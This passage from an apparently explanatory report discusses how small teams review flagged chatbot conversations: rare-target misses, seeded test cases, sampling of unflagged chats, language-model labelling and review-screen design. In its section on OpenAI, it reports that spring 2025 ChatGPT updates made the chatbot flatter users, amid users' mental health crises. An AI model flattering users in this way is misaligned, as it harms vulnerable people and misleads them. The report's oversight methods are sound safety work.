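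The effect seems to get worse for extremely rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

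| Task | Target common | Missed | Target rare | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial baggage images | 50% | 7% | 1% | 30% |
| Mammograms | 50% | 12% | About 1% | 30% |
| Baggage game, individual items | Over 1% | 8% | Under 0.15% | 73% |

Each comparison has weaknesses. The radiologists' two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, although radiologists would presumably try harder when the patients seemed real. The rarest items in the game may have been harder to see. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, perhaps because its task was easy.

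All three comparisons use images, whereas a reviewer has to read a transcript in order and interpret it. A simulated office job provides some evidence from text. Each person handled 300 emails, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than at higher rates. But at 1%, each person saw only three attacks, and an email is much shorter than most chats that need review.

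People miss more targets when targets are rare, and researchers usually give two reasons: people demand more evidence before reporting a target, and they give up searching sooner. A chat reviewer could likewise read an ambiguous threat as a joke or close a 300-message log after 40 messages. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that in some tasks people also get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button too quickly. Letting reviewers undo their last few decisions would be a simple precaution.

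The prevalence a reviewer faces is the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, which is the detector's precision. A more precise detector therefore makes real cases less rare in the queue as well as reducing the workload. But some kinds of case can be very rare even when real cases overall are common. If half the flags in a queue are correct and nearly all of those concern self-harm, a planned attack might still appear only once in several thousand flagged conversations. The results from the baggage game suggest that frequent self-harm cases would not keep reviewers alert to planned attacks.

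### Reducing the number of poor alerts

An operator can start by counting the confirmed problems each detector or rule finds and retiring the ones that rarely find any. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell modestly, from 93% to 86%.

An operator needs to have enough of a rule's flags reviewed before retiring it. If reviewers have read 300 flags and confirmed none, the rule's true precision could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after *n* trials with no successes is roughly 3/*n*. That is a good reason to drop a rule for rude language, but it isn't enough to drop a suicide rule, because a missed case could be fatal.

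Narrowing a rule that raises false alarms is often better than removing it. A manager at one security centre told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sells a product called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The centre couldn't switch the rule off without missing real attacks, but an exception for that customer's product pages would presumably have stopped most of the false alarms. An operator could make a similar exception for a known jailbreak text that its chatbot reliably refuses.

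Grouping duplicates gives reviewers less to read without dropping any detectors. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes grouping near-identical content as one of the main ways to make human review more efficient. Grouping probably saves more work on social media, where one decision can often cover every copy of an image, than in chats.

Separate queues for urgent and routine cases should also help, by raising the share of real problems in the urgent one. Suppose that 60 of the example team's 207 flags are urgent and contain five of the seven real problems. Precision then rises to 8.3% in the urgent queue and falls to 1.4% in the routine one. Reviewers would probably become less attentive to the routine queue, so it needs more checking. There is little direct evidence for this approach, as tiered alerts in hospitals have shown feasibility only at single sites.

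The case for short reading sessions is weaker than one might expect. Ndichu and colleagues include declining accuracy over a shift in their definition of alert fatigue, but they cite only analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports to support it. The radiologists who missed only 12% of cancers read 100 cases in about three hours. This evidence doesn't show how long reviewers can read chat logs before their accuracy drops, because chat logs are slower to read and often upsetting. An operator can find out by comparing how many test cases reviewers miss in the first and last hours of a session.

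### Measuring misses with seeded cases

A seeded case is a conversation with a known correct answer that the operator puts in the queue to test and maintain reviewers' attention. Similarly, many countries require airport screening software that projects an image of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray of a real bag and, when the screener detects it, immediately reveals that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

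Ordinary review records show how many problems reviewers confirmed, but not how many they read and dismissed by mistake. Suppose the example team receives 40 seeded problems in a month and misses six, a miss rate of 15%. If it also confirmed 178 real problems that month, it probably read about 178 / 0.85 ≈ 209 and missed 31 of them. With only 40 seeded cases, the plausible range for the miss rate is 7% to 29%, or between 14 and 73 missed problems. The estimate excludes problems that the detector never flagged.

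The seeded cases also need to be as hard as real ones. If the operator picks them from problems that reviewers have already caught, the measured miss rate will be too low. Evans and colleagues included some mammograms that radiologists had originally read as normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight. A chat operator should similarly include conversations that a reviewer dismissed and that later turned out to be serious.

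Harmless seeded cases are necessary too, because a reviewer could catch every seeded problem by escalating everything. With both kinds, the operator can use signal detection theory to separate a reviewer's ability to tell problems from harmless cases (sensitivity, *d′*) from their reluctance to report one (criterion, *c*):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

*H* is the share of seeded problems that the reviewer catches, *F* is the share of harmless seeded cases that they wrongly report, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the mammography study, *H* fell from 88% in the laboratory to 70% in the clinic, and *F* fell from 27% to 20%. *c* therefore rose from −0.28 to 0.16, which means the radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic. Sensitivity, *d′*, fell from 1.79 to 1.37, although the change in *F* was small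 enough to be chance. A reviewer who has become too reluctant to report problems may need reminding what a real case looks like, while one with low sensitivity probably needs training or a rest.

Reviewers' reasons are worth scoring as well, because a reviewer who gets the right answer for the wrong reason may fail on the next case. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 security staff real alarms from their own centre. The staff judged 83% of them correctly but rarely gave a correct justification.

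### Whether seeded cases improve detection

Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including slowing responses and pairing searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was bursts of practice in which targets were common and people received feedback, but false alarms rose.

Becker and colleagues compared giving test cases in one burst with scattering them through the work. Students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 real displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 test displays with feedback improved detection on the real displays, whether the tests came in one burst or were spread out. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, students found 70.5% of one kind without test displays and 78.9% when that kind appeared in most of the tests.

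False alarms stayed below about 2% throughout, probably because a T is unmistakable once someone looks at it. A worrying sentence in a chat is much more ambiguous, so a review team should expect more false alarms, as Wolfe's group saw.

When all the tests showed one kind of target, the students got better at detecting that kind but not the other. Eye tracking suggested this was because the tests drew their eyes towards shapes resembling the test targets. If this carries over to text, a team tested only on explicit suicide notes will get no better at spotting a calm plan or a private code like the Ash user's coloured shapes. The seeded set has to cover the rare kinds of problem, including faults in the chatbot's replies.

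It makes sense to tell reviewers when they miss a seeded case, but feedback on routine cases could backfire. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target, but only if they received feedback. Being told repeatedly that no target was present may teach people not to expect one, so praising reviewers for 200 correct dismissals in a row could make them more likely to miss the next real case. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes shift in the opposite direction and start to count milder examples as members of the rare category.

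Four seeded cases a day would take the example team 16 minutes, less than 2% of its reading time, and give each reviewer about 40 a month. That is enough for a rough measure but may not improve detection much. The radiologists received test cases at a very low rate and still missed 30% of them, and they learned that a case was a test only if they tried to report it as abnormal. Matching Becker and colleagues' ratio of one test to five real displays would require 41 seeded cases a day, or 2 hours 44 minutes of reading, but the team has time for only 18. A second reader for every case would take far more time but may be worthwhile for the most dangerous categories, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading.

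Reviewers might recognise the seeded cases and try harder only on those. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising one, but the researchers had invented names, birth dates and record numbers to make the cases look real. A seeded chat log would need a plausible account history, current dates and replies in the current chatbot's style, and no reviewer should see the same one twice. Reviewers should know that the operator uses seeded cases, as the radiologists did when they gave written consent. The system must also stop a seeded case before anyone acts on it outside the team, for example by calling the police about a fictional user.

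Extra exposure to disturbing text is the hardest drawback to justify. Adding four seeded problems a day to the seven real ones would increase the number of serious cases the team reads by more than half, and adding 41 would make it almost seven times as large. An operator can remove graphic detail unnecessary for the decision and use chatbot errors or subtle warning signs for many of the tests. It can't leave out severe cases entirely, because reviewers might then get worse at recognising the ones that matter most. For a small team, a few seeded cases a day, mainly of kinds it rarely sees, are probably a reasonable compromise.

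## Sampling conversations that were not flagged

Seeded cases measure what reviewers miss in the queue, but conversations that score below the detector's threshold never enter the queue. At the high threshold, the example service flags 207 conversations a day and leaves 99,793 unflagged. Three of the unflagged conversations contain a real problem, a number known only because the example is invented. A real operator could tell from the queue that its reviewers had confirmed seven problems, but not whether the detector had missed three others or 300. Recall would be 70% in the first case and about 2% in the second.

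To find out, someone has to read conversations that no detector flagged. The example team can read only about 18 of these a day, so the choice matters a good deal.

### What OpenAI was not looking for

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, found that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company was not yet searching for self-harm or psychological distress, and did not see the scale of the problem. One of the first signs came in March, when the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The newspaper later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations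 with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

Better fraud detectors would not have helped, because even perfectly accurate fraud flags would catch distressed users only by chance. Emails did help, but they are a poor guide to how common a problem is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found that on the image-sharing site Pinterest, confirmed user reports correlate only weakly with the amount of violating content people see. The link is probably even weaker in private chats.

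Reading a random sample would probably have revealed half of the problem, which was that updates that spring had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI had no test for this flattery. When OpenAI tested the April version on some users, they preferred it and came back more often. A fault that affects many replies should show up in the first few dozen conversations a reviewer reads, provided the reviewer is judging the chatbot as well as the user.

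The crises were much rarer. After releasing a new model in August, OpenAI did analyse a statistical sample, and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. At those rates, a random sample of 1,000 users would include one or two of the attached users, and half the time it would include nobody with signs of psychosis. (The rates may have been different in the spring, under the older model.)

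### What random reading can find

In a simple random sample, every unflagged conversation has the same chance of selection. If the example team reads 18 a day this way, it should expect to find

$$18 \times \frac{3}{99{,}793} \approx 0.00054 \text{ missed problems a day,}$$

or one about every 1,850 days. That is five years of reading for one case. Random reading worked for Stamatis and colleagues, whose clinicians read 600 conversations, because their base rate was 1%. On the example service, 600 random reads of unflagged conversations would have about a 2% chance of finding anything serious.

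Finding nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. If a share *p* of conversations contain a problem, the chance that *n* random reads all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* still compatible with an empty sample, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the team reads 3,000 random conversations, which takes 167 days, and finds no problem, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 100 cases a day. If only three problems a day were being missed, the team would have a 91% chance of finding none in 3,000 conversations. To bring the upper limit down to three a day, the team would have to read about 100,000 random conversations without finding a problem, which would take 15 years.

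Social networks have the same difficulty, even with far more reviewers. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, Torabi and Nimar S. (2020) estimated how much violating content remains after automated removal, at rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The example's missed problems, at 3 in 100,000, are in this range. The practical limit was a few thousand labels, and on many days reviewers found no violations, even with a carefully chosen sample. Torabi and Nimar S. recommend reporting the upper limit of the confidence interval on such days. This is good practice for a chat operator too, because "no more than about 100 a day" is more accurate than "none found", even if it is less comfortable to report.

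Random reading is still worth some of the 18 places because it measures common problems well. Suppose the chatbot gives out-of-date medical advice in 2% of conversations. In a month the team reads 540 random conversations and finds about 11 examples, from which it can estimate that the true rate is between roughly 1% and 3.6%. If the rate doubled to 4% the next month, the team would have about an even chance of seeing a statistically clear increase. The team can do this without a detector for out-of-date advice.

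Random samples also let operators track how common problems are over time, independently of the detector. When an operator lowers the detector's threshold for flagging, reviewers confirm more problems even if users behave exactly as before, but the share of problems in a random sample of all conversations, including flagged ones, stays the same.

### Reading just below the threshold

The team can find rare problems much faster if the detector scores them at least roughly correctly. Two of the three missed problems scored between the low and high thresholds of the earlier example. Suppose the third scored only a little lower, so that all three are among the 2,000 conversations just below the high threshold. If the team picks its 18 conversations at random from these 2,000, it finds a missed problem about every 37 days.

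Each find then has to stand for the conversations that nobody read. The team reads 18 of the 2,000, so every conversation in the band has a 0.9% chance of selection, and each find counts for 2,000 / 18 ≈ 111 problems. One find in 37 days therefore gives an estimate of 111 / 37 = 3 missed problems a day, which is correct. The general rule is to divide each find by its probability of selection:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in s} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

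Here *s* is the sample, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the reviewer confirms a problem and 0 if not, and *π*ᵢ is the probability that conversation *i* entered the sample. If reviewers read 18 conversations chosen at random from all the unflagged ones, one confirmed problem would count as 5,544 problems, so the estimate would stay at zero for years and then jump.

Reading near the threshold also helps the operator decide whether lowering it is worth the reading time, because the share of real problems in the band is the precision of the extra flags that a lower threshold would produce.

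Reading only conversations in the band just below the detector's threshold leaves every other conversation with no chance of selection, so the estimate covers only that band. The detector may give a very low score to a problem it was not designed to find, such as the distress that OpenAI's investigators weren't looking for. The band just below a fraud detector's threshold, for example, mostly contains conversations that resemble fraud.

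### Dividing the reads between bands

A stratified sample covers both places. The operator divides the unflagged conversations into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. If stratum *h* contains a share *W*ₕ of the conversations, and reviewers find problems in a share *p̂*ₕ of the *n*ₕ they read there, the overall estimate and its approximate variance are

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat{p}_h(1-\hat{p}_h)}{n_h}$$

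Say the team reads 12 conversations a day from the band and six from everything below it. After 100 days, it might have these results:

| Stratum | Conversations a day | Share (*W*ₕ) | Read | Problems found | Estimated missed a day | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Band below threshold | 2,000 | 0.02 | 1,200 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Everything lower | 97,793 | 0.98 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 489 |

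The estimate is 3.3 missed problems a day, with a standard error of 2.4, compared with about 13 for 1,800 purely random reads. This improvement from stratifying applies only to the band. In the lower stratum, the team found no problems, so *p̂*ₕ is zero and the variance formula also gives zero, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of 489 missed problems a day. An operator that publishes the 3.3 and its standard error without the 489 informs people only about the band, where it had some idea what to expect.

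A school could stratify conversations by year group instead of by score, and a clinic could stratify them by language. Each could then read more from the groups where it trusts the detector least. A detector tested mainly in English could miss nearly everything in Somali without visibly changing the overall figures.

Pinterest uses a smoother version in which the chance of selection rises gradually with the detector's score. Dobi and colleagues give each image or video the weight

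$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where *C*ⱼ is its number of views, *s*ⱼ its score, and the exponents *ν* and *γ* set how much views and scores count. The small constant *ε* keeps the chance of selection above zero even for items with the lowest scores. A private chat usually has one reader, so a chat operator can drop the views.

In production, weighting by score as well as views multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. The estimates stay unbiased because each item's contribution is divided by its probability of selection. If the example team got gains of this size, it would find a missed problem every 160 to 310 days instead of every 1,850, without guessing where the band should end.

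Relying too heavily on the score makes estimates less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moving from *γ* = 0 (ignoring the score) to *γ* = 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and *γ* = 2 narrowed it by a further 15% or so. With *γ* = 4, the interval was 2.9 times wider than with *γ* = 1. At that setting, a violating item with a low score has almost no chance of selection, but if one is selected, its weight is so large that it dominates the estimate. They also made the simulated detector worse while leaving the true labels unchanged. The estimates remained unbiased, but the intervals widened by 27% and 63%.

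### Looking for what is new

Some problems will be both rare and low-scoring, and these designs are unlikely to find them. Novelty-based sampling picks conversations that differ from what reviewers have already read. An operator can use a model to convert each conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that conversations with similar meanings get similar numbers. The operator then selects the conversations whose embeddings are furthest from those of any conversation already reviewed. Simpler signals of novelty include words absent from last month's logs, or a user whose sessions have grown from ten minutes to six hours.

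The Ash user's code of shapes and colours might have stood out this way, as few people write to a mental health chatbot in coloured triangles. But so would pasted error messages, poems, unusual languages and a cat on the keyboard. Most novel conversations are harmless, so the operator should limit how many similar ones it selects. (Grouping conversations by topic, which the section on dashboards covers, helps with this.)

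The number of problems found this way cannot be used to estimate how common they are. If the system always takes the three strangest conversations, every other conversation has no chance of being selected, and weighting cannot correct for that. Novelty sampling is for discovering new kinds of problems. The operator can then write a detector for each kind or look for it in the random sample. Using three of the 18 daily reads for this seems reasonable, though that number is a guess, and it is unclear how well the method would work on chat logs.

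### Using a language model as the first reader

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each of three policy areas, far more than its reviewers could read. A language model with written instructions does most of the labelling, which costs about 95% less per thousand labels than human review, and people check a random sample of its labels. A chat operator could label its unflagged conversations the same way.

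For measuring rare problems, the difficulty is the model's false positives. If the true rate is *θ*, and the model has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the rate it reports is

$$\theta^{(L)} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

In the example, *θ* is only 0.003% for unflagged conversations. A model with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would mark about 103 of these conversations a day, fewer than three of them correctly.

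An operator that knows *r* and *f* can solve the equation for the true rate, a step known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta^{(L)} - f}{r - f}$$

When problems are this rare, the correction needs a more accurate value of *f* than reviewers can get. Suppose they check 3,000 harmless conversations and find that the model wrongly marked three. The plausible range for *f* is then 0.02% to 0.29%, or 20 to 290 false marks a day, which is too wide to support an estimate of three missed problems.

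The same model would, however, be extremely useful for finding cases. If the team spent its 18 reads on a random selection of those 103 conversations, it would find a missed problem about every two days. That estimate is optimistic, because a second model will tend to miss what the first one missed. But even if the second model recognised only 30% of the missed problems, the team would find one about every six days, compared with one every 37 days from reading the band. The larger audit by Stamatis and colleagues provides some direct evidence from chats, since a language model caught 80 cases that the app's own classifier had missed. An operator that has the budget to run a second model over its unflagged conversations should probably do so before asking people to read near the threshold.

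A second model is still a detector built to find what its instructions describe, so it can't replace the random sample, which requires no prior idea of what might be wrong.

Chat operators shouldn't follow Pinterest's system in using the labels only for measurement and never to act against content or users. That restriction is sensible for images that break a rule, but when a reviewer reading a sample finds a user planning suicide, the case should go straight to the front of the queue.

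### Sampling people or conversations

A user who has 50 conversations a week is 50 times as likely to appear in a random sample of conversations as a user who has one. Sampling by conversation therefore estimates the share of conversations with a problem, while sampling by user estimates the share of users affected. These shares can differ widely, as OpenAI's figures for messages and weekly users do.

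Heavy users may also be most at risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Sampling by conversation will select such people more often, which helps reviewers find them but overstates how many there are.

Some problems are visible only across several conversations. To catch these, an operator can sample in two stages, first picking users and then picking conversations from each. Suppose the example service has 40,000 users a day, and the team picks nine of them and reads two conversations from each. If a user had only two conversations that day, each has a 9 in 40,000 chance of selection and gets a weight of about 4,400. If the user had 20, each has a tenth of that chance and a weight of about 44,000. The resulting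 estimates are somewhat less precise than if every conversation came from a different person, because two conversations by the same person tend to be alike.

Two-stage sampling is also more intrusive, because a reviewer reads several private conversations from a user who was chosen at random and has given no cause for suspicion. Even under ordinary random sampling, someone who has one unflagged conversation with the example service every day has about a 6% chance each year that a reviewer will read one of them. The operator should disclose this sampling in its privacy notice and remove names before review, but keep a way to identify a user who is in danger.

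### How Meta and YouTube measure what gets through

The large social networks have published estimates of this kind for years. They call the measure prevalence, meaning the share of views that went to rule-breaking content. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explained in 2021 that the company samples videos and sends them to reviewers, partly to learn about violating content its systems might miss. The figures here come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and Google's *Transparency Report*.

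| Service and content | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) |
| YouTube, all violations except spam | 0.63–0.72% (Q4 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (Q4 2024) |

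These ranges are very narrow. A simple random sample would need about 1.3 million reviews a quarter to give an interval 0.01 percentage points wide around YouTube's rate, and that many reviews would take the example team nearly 200 years.

The confidence intervals are also narrower than the real uncertainty. YouTube acknowledges that its 95% intervals ignore mistakes by reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows how much those mistakes can matter. Instagram's estimate for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter, but Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, so the actual amount of nudity may not have changed.

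In the same March 2026 document, Meta said that its next reports would include measurements made with AI tools. It attributes the later fall in nudity on Facebook to the use of language models to close gaps in enforcement, and the rise in violent content to real-world events. Both explanations are plausible, but they are harder to check because the measuring method changed in the same period.

Rule changes can also shift the measured rate of violations. When YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, its violation rate rose slightly because videos that had been allowed now counted as violations, according to YouTube's log of changes. A chat operator that revises its definition of a problem should have reviewers reread part of an old sample under the new definition. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in the rate came from users' behavior or from the new definition.

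In the spring of 2020, the pandemic left YouTube short of reviewers, and it could not review all of its samples. It cautions that data from parts of that period may not be representative. A small team like the one in the example would have this problem constantly if it sampled only when it had time to spare. Its 18 spare reads disappear on busy days, and a day with unusually many flags may be the day something new is going wrong. The operator should reserve time for sampling, even if a few minor flags have to wait until the next day.

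### Retraining on flagged conversations alone

Operators often use reviewers' decisions to retrain the detector. If reviewers have read only flagged conversations, the new detector learns to tell real problems from false alarms among those conversations, but it gets no examples of problems the old one missed.

Suppose ten pupils a day write to a school's chatbot about self-harm, six in plain words and four in slang that the detector doesn't recognise. Reviewers confirm the six it flags. After retraining, the detector raises fewer false alarms and still catches every case in the review records, so its recall appears to be 100% when it is 60%. The slang then spreads until seven of the ten pupils use it. Reviewers now confirm three cases a day, and the school may conclude that self-harm has halved.

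The problem of missed slang gets worse if the operator trains the detector on unflagged conversations as examples of harmless text, which is tempting because there are so many of them. A few mislabelled conversations among 100,000 would normally do little damage, but these may be the only training examples of that slang, and all of them train the detector to treat it as harmless.

Adding the sampled conversations to the training data corrects part of this. But reviewers reading near the threshold find only one missed problem every 37 days, or about ten a year, compared with some 2,500 confirmed from flags. The operator can give each of the ten a weight of 111, as in the estimate, but a model trained that way may just memorise them. Cases reported by users or their families, and realistic examples written by people who know the slang, would add variety.

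The operator should also keep part of the random sample out of training and use it to test each new version of the detector. Pinterest takes its measurements with a language model separate from the models that enforce its rules. If an operator retrains the measuring model and the detector on the same flags, both will come to miss the same conversations, and the measured rate of missed problems will fall as the detector gets worse.

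## How a conversation is shown to the reviewer

Reviewers judge both flagged and randomly sampled conversations from what is on the screen. On the example service, a reviewer spends four minutes on a case, enough time to read four or five hundred words of chat and record a decision. The case view, the screen for reading and deciding on one conversation, largely determines which words the reviewer reads.

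### Two messages that mislead on their own

Suppose a user who is writing a novel asks a chatbot, "How long until someone finds her in the reservoir?" and a detector flags the message. In the exchange before it, the user and the chatbot were discussing the pacing of chapter nine, and the chatbot suggested that the detective should arrive later. Without that exchange, the message reads like a question from a murderer.

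Another user asks, "What time does it get dark on Tuesday?" in a conversation otherwise about the weather. Five days earlier, he told the chatbot that his former manager had ruined his life. Two days after that he asked when her office closes, and the next day he wanted help writing an advert to give away his dog.

A careful reviewer would probably make these decisions:

| What the reviewer sees | Reservoir message | Tuesday message |
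| --- | --- | --- |
| The message alone | Escalate (wrong) | Dismiss (wrong) |
| Two exchanges on either side | Dismiss (right) | Dismiss (wrong) |
| The full conversation | Dismiss (right) | Dismiss (wrong) |
| The user's past week | Dismiss (right) | Escalate (right) |

Escalating the Tuesday message is right even if the man turns out to be harmless, because someone with more expertise should look at the pattern.

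A list of his earlier flags might be empty, since none of his messages scores above the threshold on its own. A detector that combines several conversations should therefore send the case view the messages it combined. Otherwise the reviewer will see only a question about sunset and dismiss it.

Users can also claim to be writing fiction to disguise a harmful request. Three weeks of draft chapters are good evidence that someone is writing a novel, but saying "this is for a story" just before asking for working instructions is not good evidence. The reviewer needs to see any earlier drafts to tell these cases apart.

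### The parts of the case view

The times in this table assume that a user's message has 30 words, a chatbot's reply has 150, and reviewers read 240 words a minute. One exchange then takes 45 seconds to read, or 15 seconds if the screen shows only the first 30 words of the reply. The times for the other parts are guesses.

| Part | Error it prevents | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged message and full reply | Overlooking the flagged passage in a long log | 45 seconds |
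| Two exchanges before and two after, replies folded | Taking fiction, jokes or quotations literally | 60 seconds |
| The user's earlier flags | Treating a worsening situation as a single incident | 15 seconds |
| The policy text that applies | Applying an old or half-remembered rule | 25 seconds |
| Decision form | Leaving out the reason, or the chatbot's part in the problem | 30 seconds |
| Full transcript of 300 messages | Missing something far from the flag | Nearly two hours, or 38 minutes with replies folded |
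| Keyboard shortcuts | Few errors | Saves perhaps 5 seconds |

Without the full transcript and the shortcuts, a case takes just under three minutes, which leaves 65 seconds of the four minutes. Over 207 cases a day, that adds up to 3 hours 44 minutes, enough for the team to read about six 300-message logs with the replies folded, or two in full.

The case view should open at the flagged message. If the flag is on the 240th message and the reviewer starts at the top, they will read for an hour and a half before reaching it. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a one-screen tool they used to check pairs of synthetic conversations. One conversation in each pair contained a planted bad answer. Each turn is a collapsible card, and the card with the planted error starts open, labelled with the type of error. Five tabs hold an overview, the plans for the conversations, the transcripts,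 the automatic checks and the verdicts of 21 language models. The annotator marks the pair as clean, ambiguous or noise and adds a note.

A reviewer who starts at the flagged message may not read the rest of the conversation. The novelist, for example, might have mentioned her own suicidal thoughts forty messages earlier. Tang and colleagues' procedure includes a search for competing errors in the supposedly good conversation, which took the most work of its five steps. A less laborious precaution is to let reviewers move between all the messages that a detector scored fairly high. Playlab, a platform for building educational chatbots, offers a way to jump to messages that need attention.

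The messages after the flagged one matter as much as those before it, because the user may explain that an apparent threat was a song lyric, or may repeat the threat. Collapsing the chatbot's replies saves time but can hide the chatbot's mistakes, so the replies should stay expanded when the flag concerns the chatbot.

The screen should show the date and text of each earlier flag, not just the number of flags. Showing the previous decision straight away could lead the reviewer to repeat it, as clinicians tended to do when a reminder was repeated. The screen could hide that decision until the reviewer has chosen a provisional answer.

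If the interface shows the policy rule for the category the detector picked, the reviewer should also be able to open related rules without leaving the case, because the detector may have picked the wrong category. Most of the harassment and hate flags that Zeng and colleagues examined were requests for toxic content, so a reviewer who saw only a rule against abusing the chatbot might dismiss them.

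The decision form needs separate answers about the user and the chatbot, and a "can't tell" option so that reviewers don't have to guess. An extra field that takes ten seconds to fill in uses 35 minutes a day across the team, enough time to read eight more cases.

Keyboard shortcuts that save five seconds a case would free 17 minutes a day, or time for about four more cases, but they also make accidental actions more likely. Single keys are fine for moving around the log and for minor decisions that the reviewer can undo, but a report to the police should require a confirmation step. Dismissing a case should also take about as much effort as confirming one, because a tired reviewer has a reason to dismiss if dismissing takes one key and confirming takes a long form.

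*GAZE* (Krishna, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a video review tool in which reviewers go from flag to flag in order of priority instead of playing the whole recording. For each flag, they see its type, the detector's confidence and the evidence, such as still frames or a piece of transcript. They then accept the suggested action (blurring a face, for example), adjust it, or override it with a justification. Doubtful items go to a second review. Requiring a justification only for disagreement could push reviewers towards agreeing with the tool, so a chat operator would do better to ask for a short reason either way.

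Reviewers using GAZE took about 30% less time to review recordings of one to eight hours than the recordings lasted. Short clips took as long as their running time or slightly longer. Because the comparison was with running time, these results measure the benefit of skipping unflagged footage. Opening a chat at the flag probably also helps most when the chat is long.

### How much context to show

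In experiments on online comments, showing annotators the context changed some of their judgements, but not always in the same direction. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes two such experiments. In one, annotators saw 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages together with the title and the previous comment, and 5% of the labels changed, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. In the other, annotators relabelled 8,000 tweets with the whole preceding thread, and the share they called abusive fell from 18% to 10%.

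Larger comparisons also give conflicting results on whether context raises or lowers toxicity ratings. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), one group of annotators judged 10,000 comments without context and called 0.6% toxic, while another group judged 10,000 other comments with context and called 1.5% toxic. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) compared ratings of the same 10,000 posts with and without the previous post. Most ratings stayed the same, and most of those that changed were less toxic with the previous post shown. Most of the corrections in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) were also from toxic to non-toxic.

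Context will mostly clear false alarms in a queue of flagged messages, because nearly everything there already looks bad. It is more likely to reveal a problem in a random sample of unflagged conversations, where nearly everything looks harmless. A sampled conversation has no flagged message to open at, so the case view should start at the beginning and the operator should allow more time for the review.

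All these experiments concern insults in short public posts, often with only one earlier comment as context. They are weak evidence about judging suicide risk in a 300-message chat, where context could matter much more.

Adding information to the screen takes reviewers' time. In *TIDE* (2023), annotators took 33 seconds to judge a comment's toxicity from the text alone, and 60 seconds when the screen also highlighted words about identity groups and gave background on them. They took 46 seconds when the screen added the words' connotations too, so the time doesn't simply rise with the amount of text. An extra 27 seconds on each of the example team's 207 daily cases would add 93 minutes of work a day, but the team has only 72 minutes to spare.

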